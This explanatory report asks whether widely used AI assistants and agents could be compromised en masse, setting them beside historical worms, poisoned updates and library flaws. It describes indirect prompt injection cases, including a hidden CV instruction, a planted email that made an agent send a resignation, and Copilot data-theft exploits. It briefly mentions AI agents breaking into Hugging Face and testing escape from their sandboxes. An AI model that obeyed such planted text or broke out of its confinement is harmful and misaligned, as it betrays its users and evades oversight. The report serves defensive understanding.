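# Widely deployed AI assistants as targets for mass compromise

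## What mass compromise means and how an AI assistant is built

An AI assistant is a product that answers users with the help of a language model, a program that reads text and produces more text. It may also read the user's data and act through software tools. ChatGPT, Microsoft 365 Copilot and the open-source OpenClaw are examples. An assistant that carries out several steps by itself is called an agent. Hundreds of millions of people use copies of a few such products, and many have connected their mail, files and accounts. An assistant with that access reads a lot of text written by strangers. If one flaw, or one instruction hidden in a message, let an attacker into one user's account, the same method might work on very many others. How assistants work and which parts their users share determine whether it would, and how the danger compares with the worms, library flaws and poisoned updates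 since 1988.

A vulnerability is a flaw in the design, code or running of a system that an attacker can use to break its security. An exploit is what the attacker uses to take advantage of that flaw, such as a piece of code, a crafted file or, with assistants, sometimes just a paragraph of English. The attack surface is every place where an outsider can put data into a system or get data out. For a web server, that means network ports and forms. For an assistant connected to a mailbox, it includes the text of every incoming message, whoever sent it.

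Mass compromise means that an attacker gains unauthorised control of, or data from, very many users' systems through one flaw or one method. There is no standard threshold for "very many", but the number matters less than how little extra work each victim takes once the attacker has found the flaw. In a targeted breach, the attacker works on one victim's particular defences and must repeat most of that work for the next victim. The distinction is less clear when the victim is a supplier. An intruder on an assistant vendor's servers has breached one company, but if those servers hold the conversations and account access of millions of people, and the intruder can reach them, the result is a mass compromise.

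A mass outage can affect as many machines as a mass compromise without any attacker. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its Falcon software, which crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many machines then had to be repaired by hand. This was not a compromise, because nobody stole data or took control. It still shows how far a compromise could reach, since an attacker able to write such an update could have reached the same machines just as fast.

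This report covers attacks on AI assistants, which may come from a person who uses a mailing list and no AI. AI systems that carry out attacks themselves are a separate subject. The Shadowserver Foundation, which scans the internet for security problems, now looks daily for exposed copies of 15 frameworks that let language-model agents probe and break into systems with little human help (*Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild*, 2026). In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The two subjects overlap when a hijacked assistant then acts for the attacker.

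### One request, part by part

Suppose a user types "summarise today's mail". The app sends those words to the vendor's servers, where the harness processes them. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that assembles the model's input, runs its tools and stores its memory. It first assembles the context, which is all the text, whoever wrote it, that the model reads before producing its next output. The harness fills the context with the vendor's standing instructions, a list of available tools, relevant notes from earlier sessions (the memory) and the user's request.

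The model can only produce text, so to read a user's mail it outputs a request for a tool, in this case a search for messages that arrived since midnight. A tool is a function that the harness runs when the model's output calls for it, such as searching mail, reading a file, fetching a web page or sending a message. The harness checks that the user has allowed this tool, then runs it through a connector, the link to an outside account such as Gmail or Outlook, using a credential that the user granted during setup. The search might return forty messages, and the harness adds their text to the context.

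The model then reads the whole context again, which now includes forty messages from colleagues, shops and strangers. It produces either the summary or another tool request, perhaps to open an attachment, and the loop repeats until the model produces an answer. The harness shows the answer to the user and may save a note to memory. Add-ons extend the loop. One kind, called a skill, gives the assistant a new ability. A skill often consists mostly of written instructions, which the harness also places in the context.

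All text therefore reaches the model through one channel. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that in OpenClaw, all input text influences the output, regardless of its source. This allows indirect prompt injection, in which an assistant follows instructions placed in an email or web page as if its user had given them. OpenClaw also loads its standing files, which hold its rules of behaviour, at the start of every session without checking who last changed them. By default, it runs tool requests based on the model's output alone.

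How much of this machinery users share depends on the part and on whether they use an assistant hosted by a vendor or an agent they run themselves.

| Part | Hosted assistant (ChatGPT, Microsoft 365 Copilot) | Self-hosted agent (OpenClaw) |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Shared: one range of models serves all users | The owner's choice; owners who choose alike share a model |
| Harness | Shared, on the vendor's servers | Copies on owners' machines, identical within a version |
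| Context | Each user's own, around largely common vendor instructions | Each owner's own, built partly from editable files |
| Memory | Own contents, in a shared storage service | Own files |
| Connectors | Shared code, own accounts and credentials | Identical code, own accounts and credentials |
| Tools | Shared set, own permissions | Identical built-in set, own settings |
| Add-ons | Identical copies for all who install the same one | Identical copies, many from one marketplace, ClawHub |
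| Servers | The vendor's, shared | The owner's machine or a rented one |

A flaw in a shared harness exposes every user at once, and the vendor can fix it for all of them with one change. Identical copies on separate machines have the same flaw, but the attacker has to reach each machine and each owner has to install the fix. Memory, credentials and permissions are the main parts that belong to a single user. Differences in these parts can make an attack that works on one user fail on another, and they also hold the data and access that attackers want.

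Monoculture (a population of systems so alike that one flaw affects most of them) can come from a shared harness as well as a shared model, though people who worry about it tend to have the model in mind. On its July earnings call, Microsoft (2026) described a system that keeps harness, context and memory separate from any one family of models, so that each model is replaceable. By October, 90% of Copilot queries used a mode that routes tasks among several models (*Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). An attack tuned to the quirks of one model might therefore miss a good part of Copilot's traffic. But Microsoft now offers Copilot's harness to customers who build their own agents, which spreads the same code further.

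Products from different companies also share components. In the same July call, Microsoft named ChatGPT among the users of its Web IQ service, which supplies agents with material from the web, and announced an always-on personal agent "powered by OpenClaw". A flaw in Web IQ or OpenClaw could therefore be present in products that look like rivals, though each product's protections might still stop an exploit.

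### The scale of use

OpenAI says ChatGPT passed one billion weekly users in August 2026 and had 1.2 billion by late September, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. At a briefing on 2 December, OpenAI said more than 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026).

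A weekly user who only asks for recipes gives an attacker little to exploit. Mass compromise matters most for people whose assistant can read private data and act. OpenAI now sells agents of this kind, called "dots", which stay on all the time. According to Mediasat, dots watch connected mail and calendars without prompting and browse on their own cloud computer. With permission, they sign in to websites using stored passwords. Some can also pay for purchases, but the user has to confirm each payment. Dots come with paid plans, so the 100 million people on those plans are an upper limit on the number of users, not an estimate of it. In ChatGPT Enterprise workspaces, dots are on by default, so individual employees don't decide whether to turn them on.

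Microsoft 365 Copilot works inside company mail, documents and chats. Microsoft reported over 30 million paid Copilot seats in July 2026. That is still the latest total, because the company gave no new user number in October (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*). *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results* (Redmond, 2026) puts all paid Microsoft 365 seats at 470 million, so perhaps 6 or 7% of them have Copilot, which leaves plenty of room to grow.

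OpenClaw is far smaller and much harder to count. Zhang and colleagues cite the project's own telemetry for more than 40,000 active instances in April 2026. Other figures come from scans for instances that anyone can reach over the public internet, which is a different thing from being active:

- Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* (2026) found 21,639 on 31 January, most of which still asked visitors for an access token.
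- SecurityScorecard, another security firm, found 40,214 in February, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*.
- A blog post on longform.social cites 135,000 from SecurityScorecard, also for February, and 63,070 from Censys for 31 March.
- ClawBeat's *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (2026), a machine-written summary of an Axios report, gives over 54,000 exposed control panels in October.

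Scans pick up idle installations and miss agents behind home routers, so it is hard to give a more precise count than "at least tens of thousands."

On these numbers, ChatGPT has some 30,000 weekly users for every active OpenClaw instance that the telemetry counted, so even a total compromise of OpenClaw would be small compared with a modest one of ChatGPT. OpenClaw is easy to experiment on because it is open source, and anyone can install a private copy and attack it. The results apply to hosted assistants only to the extent that they share OpenClaw's design.

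### The argument in five premises

The case that widely used assistants invite mass compromise rests on five claims:

1. Many people depend on one component in the same form.
2. Outsiders can put input before that component.
3. One attack works on a large share of the copies.
4. A successful attack yields something of value.
5. The attack reaches many victims before anyone repairs the flaw or contains the damage.

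If all five conditions hold for an assistant, one attacker could use one flaw to compromise very many of its users. An attack that misses even one condition may still do harm, but of a different kind, such as several separate break-ins or a nuisance that gains the attacker nothing.

The figures above strongly suggest that many people depend on the same components. The product itself gives outsiders access, because an assistant that summarises mail has to read mail from strangers.

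Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable* reports that an intruder who takes over a single OpenClaw instance gets stored passwords and access keys, possibly the whole file system with its browser profiles, and the ability to send messages in the owner's name on WhatsApp or Telegram. SecurityScorecard, in the Infosecurity Magazine report, called this a "concentration of risk", meaning that one person's accounts all depend on one program, whereas monoculture concentrates risk across many people. An assistant can have both kinds of concentration, in which case the total loss is the loss to each victim multiplied by the number of victims.

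According to the *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in October that the company separates "intelligence from authority", which in practice means enforcing identity, permissions and containment outside the model. If that works, an attacker who steers the model still gets only what the surrounding software permits. The principle is sound, but the statement offers no test of it. Permissions also have to be wide enough for the assistant to do its job, and a mail assistant that can't read mail is useless.

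It is much less clear whether one attack works on most copies, and whether it can reach them before the flaw is fixed. An attacker may also not need to compromise "a large share" of them. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack reaches one in ten of Copilot's 30 million seats before Microsoft reacts, and succeeds against one in a hundred of those. That makes 30,000 victims and 2.97 million failed attempts. Any of those failures might leave a trace that alerts the vendor, so a low success rate gives the attacker less time even where it doesn't greatly reduce the number of victims.

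The list leaves out self-copying on purpose, because an attacker can reach many victims without it. Someone who can send a harmful email to one address can send it to ten million, as spammers do every day, or can put the text on a web page that many assistants will read. Much of the alarm about assistants is based on the most familiar kind of mass compromise, a worm, which copies itself from victim to victim without further work by the attacker. Epidemiologists use the reproduction number, R0, for the average number of new victims that one victim infects while everyone else is still susceptible. An attack with an R0 of zero, which never spreads between victims, can still be a mass compromise if the attacker delivers it to everyone directly. Copying helps the attacker reach victims they cannot address, such as those behind a company filter that blocks strangers and lets colleagues through,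 and it keeps the attack going after someone shuts down the original sender.

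## How shared software was exploited on a mass scale before

Since 1988, attacks on shared software have reached large numbers of victims by four routes. Some worms searched the network for machines with a particular flaw. Others spread through content that people opened or viewed. Some attackers broke into a supplier and sent out their code with its updates. Others exploited flaws in libraries, shared code that thousands of programs include, so anyone who learned of a flaw could attack any program that exposed it. The route largely determined how fast the attack spread, who could stop it, and whether victims could have protected themselves.

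### Worms that find machines by themselves

On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copied itself between VAX and Sun-3 computers running versions of Berkeley Unix. It exploited a debugging feature of sendmail, the standard mail program, that let a sender pass commands to the receiving machine. It also attacked finger, a service that reported who was logged in. The worm sent finger more text than its buffer (a fixed area of memory) could hold, and the excess overwrote memory that controlled what finger did next. The worm also guessed weak passwords and used settings that let people log in from one trusted machine to another without a password. The finger attack worked only on the VAX, because Morris had written it for that machine, but the other methods worked on both.

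The Morris worm is usually said to have infected 6,000 machines, a tenth of the internet at the time, but this figure is weak. Paul Graham, a friend of Morris's, wrote in his essay *The Submarine* (2005) that he was there when someone came up with it by guessing that the internet had 60,000 computers and that the worm had reached 10% of them. The worm ran so many copies of itself that machines stopped responding, though it stole and deleted nothing. Morris had it check whether a machine already held a copy, but one time in seven it installed another anyway. The appeals court that upheld his conviction in 1991 put the cost of dealing with the worm at between $200 and more than $53,000 per site.

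Code Red attacked IIS, Microsoft's web server, through a buffer overflow in an indexing feature that many owners did not know they were running. David Moore, Colleen Shannon and kc claffy measured its spread in *Code-Red* (2002) by monitoring a large block of unused internet addresses, which would receive connections only from something trying addresses blindly. On 19 July 2001 the worm infected more than 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours, peaking at over 2,000 new infections a minute. A version released a week earlier had spread far less because every copy tried the same list of supposedly random addresses. The later version fixed this. Most of the victims were home users and small businesses. *Code-Red* cites an estimate of more than $2.6 billion in costs, including those from later strains, though such totals rest more on assumptions about lost working time than on recorded losses.

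The Slammer worm, which began spreading on 25 January 2003, was much faster than Code Red. It attacked Microsoft's SQL Server 2000 database and a small edition of it that other software makers built into their products. The worm was 376 bytes long and fitted into a single packet. Code Red had to open a connection to each address it tried and wait for an answer, whereas Slammer could send packets as fast as the infected machine's network link allowed. According to *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), by Moore, Vern Paxson and colleagues, the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute, against about 37 minutes for Code Red. Within ten minutes Slammer had reached more than 90% of the vulnerable machines, at least 75,000 in all. Administrators could not have reacted in time, so only protection already in place made a difference. Slammer carried no destructive code,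 but its traffic alone disabled cash machines and led to cancelled flights.

WannaCry, which began on 12 May 2017, added a way to make money by encrypting files and demanding a ransom. It entered through a flaw in Windows file sharing, using an attack tool that the US National Security Agency had developed and a group called the Shadow Brokers had published that April. The UK National Audit Office's *Investigation: WannaCry cyber attack and the NHS* (2017) reports more than 200,000 affected computers in at least 100 countries. In England the attack disrupted at least 81 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other health services, and the NHS estimated that more than 19,000 appointments were cancelled. The Department of Health later put the cost to the NHS at £92 million.

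Microsoft had published a patch before each of these three attacks on its software. The National Audit Office found that every NHS organisation WannaCry infected was running unpatched or unsupported Windows, even though NHS Digital had sent warnings in March and April. A patch is therefore weak protection when each owner has to install it.

### Worms carried by content

A firewall that blocks unsolicited incoming connections stops a worm like Slammer at the edge of a company's network. But it lets through the email and web pages people need, and a worm can travel inside those.

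ILOVEYOU began spreading on 4 May 2000 as an email attachment. It was a script, a small program, but it looked like a text file because Windows hid the last part of the file name by default. When the recipient opened it, Windows ran it with all of that person's rights. The script overwrote pictures and other files and mailed itself to every address in the Outlook address book, so most later victims received it from someone they knew. By 8 May, the CERT Coordination Center, a US body that handles security incidents, had reports from more than 650 sites covering more than 500,000 systems. Other estimates put the number of systems in the tens of millions and the damage at several billion dollars, but neither is based on a comparable count.

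Microsoft had designed Outlook and Windows so that scripts could run from an attachment, read the address book and send mail. Because there was no bug to correct, Microsoft had to restrict these features. An Outlook update that summer blocked attachments containing programs and required the user's approval before another program could send mail.

ILOVEYOU still needed someone to open an attachment. The Samy worm, which Samy Kamkar released on the social network MySpace in October 2005, needed only a visit to a profile page. It worked as follows:

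1. MySpace let members decorate their profiles with HTML, the language in which web pages are written. A web page can also contain scripts, which run in the browser of whoever views the page, so MySpace filtered scripts out of what members submitted.
2. Kamkar found ways of writing a script that the filter did not recognise but that some browsers, including Internet Explorer, still ran. He put one in his own profile, where MySpace stored it as ordinary profile text.
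3. When a logged-in member opened the profile, MySpace's server sent the page and the browser ran the script. The browser had no means of telling Kamkar's text from MySpace's own, because both arrived from MySpace. The script could now send MySpace any request that the viewer could send.
4. To stop other websites from forging such requests, MySpace put a random code into its forms and expected the same code back. That defence failed here. The script was already running inside a MySpace page, so it could read the code and return it.
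5. The script sent Kamkar a friend request in the viewer's name. It then added a line calling him the viewer's hero to the viewer's profile, together with a copy of itself.
6. Anyone who later viewed that profile went through the same steps, whether or not they had ever heard of Kamkar.

Kamkar's published timeline gives the growth in his friend requests, a reasonable proxy for infected profiles. He had 221 after about eight hours, 6,373 by 1:30 in the afternoon and 917,084 by 6:20 in the evening. Over that afternoon the number doubled roughly every 40 minutes, close to Code Red's pace, although each infection required a person to view a page. The number passed one million in less than 20 hours, and MySpace then took the site offline to remove the script. The damage was mostly limited to that outage and the cleaning of the profiles, but only because Kamkar had written the script to do so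 little, when one with the same access could have read private messages.

The Samy worm is the older case most like a hidden instruction in a hosted AI assistant. A stranger's text sat on a shared service, and software acting for the reader treated it as a command and carried it out with the reader's access. But MySpace's engineers could in principle keep scripts out with a strict enough filter, because the rules of HTML and of the browser's scripting language define what a script is. English has no such rules to separate instructions from other text.

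### Poisoned updates

M.E.Doc was accounting software that a large share of Ukrainian companies used to file their taxes. Attackers, whom the US and UK governments identified as Russian military intelligence, gained control of its update server. The security company ESET later found that updates from April, May and June 2017 contained a backdoor (a hidden way in). On 27 June the attackers used this access to deliver NotPetya, which displayed a ransom demand but destroyed data beyond recovery.

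NotPetya spread from the first infected machine in a company across the internal network. It exploited the same Windows flaw as WannaCry, but it also collected administrators' passwords from memory and used them to log in to other machines, so one unpatched machine could be enough to bring down hundreds of patched ones. It reached foreign companies through their internal connections to offices in Ukraine.

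Microsoft counted more than 12,500 machines in Ukraine that encountered NotPetya, and found infections in 64 other countries. The true total must be much higher, since Maersk's chairman said the following January that the shipping company alone had to reinstall 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers. In 2018 Tom Bossert, a former White House homeland security adviser, confirmed to *Wired* an estimate of $10 billion in total damage. NotPetya infected fewer machines than Code Red by any published count, but it cost more because it destroyed what it reached and many of its victims were large companies whose machines had trusted access to one another.

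The attackers who broke into SolarWinds used a similar route for espionage. SolarWinds made Orion, a program that companies and government agencies use to monitor their networks. The attackers, who worked for Russia's foreign intelligence service according to the US government, altered Orion's code while SolarWinds' systems were assembling it. SolarWinds then digitally signed the altered updates, as it did every release, so they passed customers' signature checks. The updates went out between March and June 2020.

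In a December 2020 filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, SolarWinds estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed a version of its software containing the backdoor. In February 2021 the White House put the number of actual victims at nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, and SolarWinds later said that fewer than 100 customers had been hacked through the backdoor. The attackers therefore went further with fewer than one in 100 recipients. The backdoor lay idle for up to two weeks after installation, then reported to the attackers which organisation it was in, and they decided whether to continue. Every deeper intrusion took skilled work and gave the victim another chance to notice, so spies who wanted to remain hidden had good reason to leave most of the 18,000 alone.

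About 18,000 organisations ran SolarWinds code that an attacker could have used against them, and this figure is the better measure of the danger in a shared component. The harm is better measured by the roughly 100 organisations that suffered a serious intrusion. The NotPetya attackers had the same sort of access and used it on everyone at once, so the gap between the two SolarWinds figures came from the attackers' aims and limited staff and had little to do with the customers' defences.

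An attack can also combine malicious updates with self-copying. Shai-Hulud, a worm in npm, the public collection of JavaScript packages, steals the credentials developers use to publish their packages and uses them to publish infected versions. When it reappeared in late 2025, it infected 754 packages, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2025). The victims were the developers of those packages and, potentially, everyone who then installed them.

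### Flaws in libraries

Attackers must get inside a supplier to poison its updates, but they can exploit a flaw in a shared library without doing so. A developer has already introduced the flaw by mistake, and the library's ordinary users have already distributed it.

Log4j is a library that Java programs use to keep logs. It replaced certain expressions in log messages with values it looked up, and a lookup could load code from a remote server. Programs routinely log text that outsiders supply, such as a user name or browser name. Anyone who could get the right expression into a log could therefore run code on the machine, because the software, as with Samy, treated a stranger's text as a command. An engineer at Alibaba reported the flaw to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains Log4j, on 24 November 2021, and it became public on 9 December under the name Log4Shell. Google's open-source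 team found that more than 35,000 Java packages, about 8% of the main public collection, depended on the flawed code, most of them through another package.

The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board examined what followed in its *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022). Attackers were widely trying to exploit the flaw within days. Yet the board knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure that used it, and nobody has produced a reliable count of victims. Most of the measurable burden was the work of finding and repairing vulnerable copies, which took one federal department 33,000 hours. The board expected some vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer.

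Someone deliberately planted the flaw in XZ Utils, a compression library found in almost every Linux system. A contributor using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years doing useful work on the project and became one of its maintainers. In February and March 2024, the contributor released two versions with a hidden backdoor. On some Linux systems, the program that handles remote logins loads this library, and the backdoor let anyone with a secret key run commands on those systems. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than usual, traced the delay to the backdoor and published his findings on 29 March. By then the compromised versions had reached mainly test editions of Linux, and no victims are known. If the backdoor had gone unnoticed for a few more months, it might have reached the stable editions that companies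 run on their servers.

The flaw in Brotli, a compression library from Google, shows a different weakness in how repairs reach users. The maintainers fixed it in the public source code without realising that it was a security hole, and they issued no new release. The decompressor mistook certain malformed data for incomplete data, so it kept adding incoming bytes to an eight-byte buffer and overwrote the memory beyond it, as IBTimes UK's *Google's Brotli Bug Could Let Hackers Hijack Apps* (2026) explains. The mistake dates from March 2018, according to IlSoftware.it's *Node2Shell, HTTP2Shell o Broccoli2Shell* (2026). A Google engineer corrected it on 27 February 2026 and described the change only as one to "detect and report invalid stream earlier", as iTnews' *Node2Shell flaw embedded in apps and dev tools far beyond Node.js* reports.

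For eight months, anyone could read the correction while new software kept shipping with the flaw. OpenAI found the problem while testing its defences, after one of its models had gained internet access in September. In the test, teams of AI agents tried to break out of their own restricted environments (Reuters, in The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). Brotli's maintainers released corrected versions on 21 October, the same day that the Node.js project, whose software is widely used to run web services, published its own warning. OpenAI described its discovery two days later.

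The security company Wiz found affected software in 91% of cloud environments, IBTimes UK reports. But an attacker can exploit a vulnerable copy only if it decompresses data from an untrusted source, as the security firm Rapid7 pointed out in Help Net Security's *Brotli bug reaches far beyond Node.js (CVE-2026-111497)* (2026). The web components of Microsoft's .NET don't decompress Brotli by default. Versions written in the Go language can crash, but Go's built-in checks prevent the memory overwrite that would give an attacker control. The 91% figure is therefore a poor measure of how many systems one attack could take over.

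There is also little evidence of actual attacks, and the Brotli flaw, though nearly universal, had few known victims, at least in its first weeks. Imperva, another security company, ran its own code on a standard build of Node.js, but only after multiple attempts. Red Hat said in late October that it had seen no reliable public exploit for taking control. The threat-monitoring firm ELLIO recorded attack traffic carrying an exploit that it said worked on vulnerable builds, but that attempt failed in laboratory replays, according to Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on*. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added Brotli to its list of exploited flaws on 27 October but did not identify the attackers or targets or say how many victims there were, according to Clubic's *Node2Shell*.

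Part of the reason is the kind of flaw. An attack that corrupts memory depends on the program's memory layout, which modern systems vary. Hacktron similarly reports that, for a pair of flaws in the web language PHP from the same month, an exploit built for one target rarely works on the next because the layout changes with the build and its extensions. Slammer could use one packet everywhere because its victims ran the same compiled program with much the same layout. Hacktron also found that leading AI models could adapt the PHP exploit to a new target in hours, so this variety protects systems less than it used to.

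Log4Shell needed no such tuning, because the attacker used a feature that worked the same way on every machine. The same was true of a flaw in React, a toolkit for building websites, that became public in December 2025. Attackers tried to exploit it within hours, according to The Hacker News' *Weekly Recap* (2025). Owners also reacted quickly. The Shadowserver Foundation's count of vulnerable internet addresses fell 63% in two days, from 77,664 on 5 December to 28,964, though each address had been open to attack until it was fixed.

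### What the cases share and what stopped them

| Case | Was a fix available before the attack? | What stopped or limited it |
|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 1988 | No | Administrators disconnected machines, and programmers at Berkeley and elsewhere sent out fixes within a day |
| Code Red, 2001 | Yes, for a month | Its own code told it to stop spreading on the 20th of the month; patching followed, mostly after it resumed in August |
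| Slammer, 2003 | Yes, for six months | Network operators blocked the port it used; owners restarted and patched their machines |
| WannaCry, 2017 | Yes, for two months | A researcher registered a web address that the worm checked before running |
| ILOVEYOU, 2000 | No; the software worked as designed | Companies shut down mail servers and filtered messages; Microsoft later restricted attachments |
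| Samy, 2005 | No | MySpace took the site offline and removed the script |
| NotPetya, 2017 | For the Windows flaw only | It ran out of connected networks; police seized M.E.Doc's servers a week later |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | No | The security company FireEye found it after nine months; FireEye, Microsoft and GoDaddy then took over the address that controlled it |
| Log4Shell, 2021 | Not in a final release | Owners filtered traffic and patched one program at a time |
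| XZ Utils, 2024 | Older versions were clean | One engineer noticed slow logins, and Linux distributors withdrew the poisoned versions |
| Brotli, 2026 | In the source code, but in no release | Each product that contains a copy has to issue its own update |

In nearly every case the victims had not chosen the component that failed, and many did not know they had it. The indexing feature came with the web server, the small edition of SQL Server came inside other products, and Log4j was usually installed as a dependency of another dependency. The attackers did not need anyone to give them new access, because the flawed component already accepted outside data in order to receive mail, serve pages or log requests.

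Stopping an attack took only hours when someone controlled a single point that every copy depended on. MySpace controlled its own site, and WannaCry and the SolarWinds backdoor each depended on one internet address, which defenders took over once they knew about it. WannaCry's weak point was an accident of its author's design, and a more careful attacker would have left it out. Without such a point, recovery depended on thousands of separate owners and suppliers. Brotli is the clearest example, because so many products carry their own copy of the decoder. According to iTnews' *Fixes for Google Brotli flaw arrive for Microsoft .NET, PHP and Linux*, Red Hat still had no corrected packages for four generations of its Linux system in late October and could only advise customers to reject Brotli traffic.

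The operator of a hosted AI assistant can shut off an attack centrally, as MySpace did. Self-hosted agents are more like the web servers that Code Red infected, which their owners had to patch individually. But a central operator has to notice an attack before it can stop it. MySpace noticed because the worm added a line calling its author a hero to a million users' profiles. The SolarWinds attackers did nothing so conspicuous and went undetected for nine months.

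## How hidden text takes control of an assistant

Instructions in English follow no fixed rules, unlike the scripts that MySpace tried to filter out. A sentence in an email can be an instruction or just something the sender wrote, depending on who is reading it and why, and a language model can't reliably tell which.

### One stream of tokens

Before the model runs, software splits the whole context into tokens, which are words or parts of words, each with its own number. The vendor's standing instructions, the user's request and the forty emails from the search become one long sequence of these numbers. The model uses that sequence to compute a probability for every possible next token, written P(next token | all tokens so far). The software uses those probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. This process can produce the words of a summary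 or a request to send an email. In the usual design, the model has no separate input for who wrote each token, so it can only infer the author from other tokens.

Harnesses give the model clues about where text came from by putting special markers around each part of the context, such as the vendor's instructions, the user's turn and a tool's result. They can also strip forged markers out of text from outside. Vendors then train the model on examples in which the right response is to follow the vendor and the user and to treat an order inside a tool's result as mere content. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes such work, called Instruction Hierarchy, which aims to make models distinguish trusted from untrusted instructions.

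Such training makes the model more likely to follow the right instructions, but nothing enforces this. The markers work only as far as the model has learned to respond to them. A processor always blocks a program that tries to write to another program's memory, but a language model has no equivalent block, and rewording an instruction can be enough to change whether the model follows it. Cato AI Labs, the research team of a network security company, found that Copilot rejected a direct instruction in an email but followed one that looked like a routine business requirement, according to TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026).

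### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

Simon Willison, a software developer, coined the term "prompt injection" in September 2022 for attacks on applications that paste a developer's instructions and somebody else's text into a single prompt. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person typing. A customer might tell a shop's chatbot to disregard the shop's instructions and promise a refund. In the indirect form, the attacker hides instructions in material that the assistant reads for someone else. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve it for interview.

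Kai Greshake, Sahar Abdelnabi and colleagues gave the first systematic account of indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). They tested planted instructions on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on applications they had built, and classified what an attacker could achieve, from data theft and fraud to false answers. They also foresaw that an email assistant could spread such instructions to its user's contacts.

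Jailbreaking aims to make a model produce something it was trained to refuse, such as directions for making a weapon, and people usually do it in their own sessions. An attacker using indirect injection need not request anything forbidden. Forwarding an email, for example, is a routine task for an assistant, and the request is wrong only because the attacker made it. Training a model to refuse dangerous topics therefore does little against injection, though an attacker can use jailbreaking techniques to make a planted instruction more persuasive. Indirect injection matters most for mass compromise because it gives an attacker a way into other people's accounts.

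Some attacks fall between direct and indirect injection. Several assistants accept links that open a new conversation with the request already filled in. If a victim clicks on a link written by an attacker, the assistant receives the attacker's words marked as the user's own, so training a model to prioritize users' instructions over strangers' can't help. SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise* describes such a case from 2026. One click on a link made Copilot search the victim's mailbox or files and send what it found to the attacker through Bing's image search. Microsoft has since fixed the vulnerability.

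### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Programs use SQL to query databases. In the early days of the web, sites that looked up customers by name often inserted the visitor's text directly into an SQL command. A visitor who typed the right punctuation could end the name early and add a command of their own, which the database then ran. This attack, called SQL injection, resembles prompt injection because in both cases a stranger supplies data that a machine executes as an instruction. The NCSC suggested in 2023 that prompt injection might become the SQL injection of the future, according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025).

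Parameterised queries solved the SQL version of this problem. The program first sends the database a command with a blank in it. The database works out the command's structure before the program sends the visitor's text to fill the blank, so the text can't change that structure, whatever characters it contains. The database can only compare the text with the names it has stored.

David C argues that prompt injection has no equivalent fix. A developer can leave a blank in a prompt and fill it with an email, but the model doesn't first fix the structure of the task and then accept the email only as data. It predicts the next token from everything at once. Detecting attacks, marking data as data and training the model to prefer instructions all try to add a distinction between instructions and data that the underlying technology lacks. He proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable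 deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges uses for their own ends. Programmers can usually fix such a program, but he thinks that with a language model they can only reduce how often the confusion happens and how much harm it does.

A further difficulty is that users sometimes want an assistant to follow instructions in outside text. A database never has to treat a customer's name as a command, but a user may reasonably tell an assistant to "do what Anna asks in her last email". Perfectly separating instructions from data would make that request impossible.

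A second model that inspects incoming text before it reaches the first has the same problem, because it also has to read the text. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Copilot for Word Can Copy Hidden Prompts Into New Documents* (2026) quotes Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist who has found several flaws in Copilot, as saying that "the content being inspected participates in the act of inspection". This is a reason not to rely on an inspector to catch everything, but it can still catch a good deal, and two models are harder for an attacker to get past than one.

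David C's history of SQL injection may be a little too optimistic in saying that it peaked around 2010 and is now rare in websites, after a decade of breaches led to better defaults. In 2023 the criminal group Cl0p used an SQL injection flaw in MOVEit Transfer, a file-transfer product, to steal data from more than 2,000 organisations. The fix had existed for many years, but the supplier had not applied it everywhere. Developers of assistants are in a worse position because they have no complete fix to apply.

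Two weeks after the NCSC post, OpenAI similarly wrote in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compared it to scams aimed at people. Atlas is OpenAI's web browser, which includes an agent that can click and type for the user. OpenAI also published an attack that its automated attacker had found. An email in the user's inbox contained instructions to write a letter of resignation. When the user asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across that email and sent the resignation to the user's chief executive instead.

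OpenAI has little to gain by overstating a weakness in its own product, so its admission carries some weight. But it also expects to make attacks steadily harder and more expensive, and a problem that is "never fully solved" could still have a failure rate low enough for most purposes. The admission also concerns only the model, not the permissions that the surrounding software enforces.

### Three conditions for stealing data

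In 2025 Willison set out when an injection can lead to data theft. The assistant must have access to private data, it must read untrusted content, and it must have some way to send data out. He called the combination the "lethal trifecta". Take away any one of the three and the theft fails:

- **Without private data**, a malicious web page may still take control of the agent, but the agent has nothing worth sending. OpenAI offers a logged-out mode in Atlas for this reason, in which the agent browses without access to the user's accounts.
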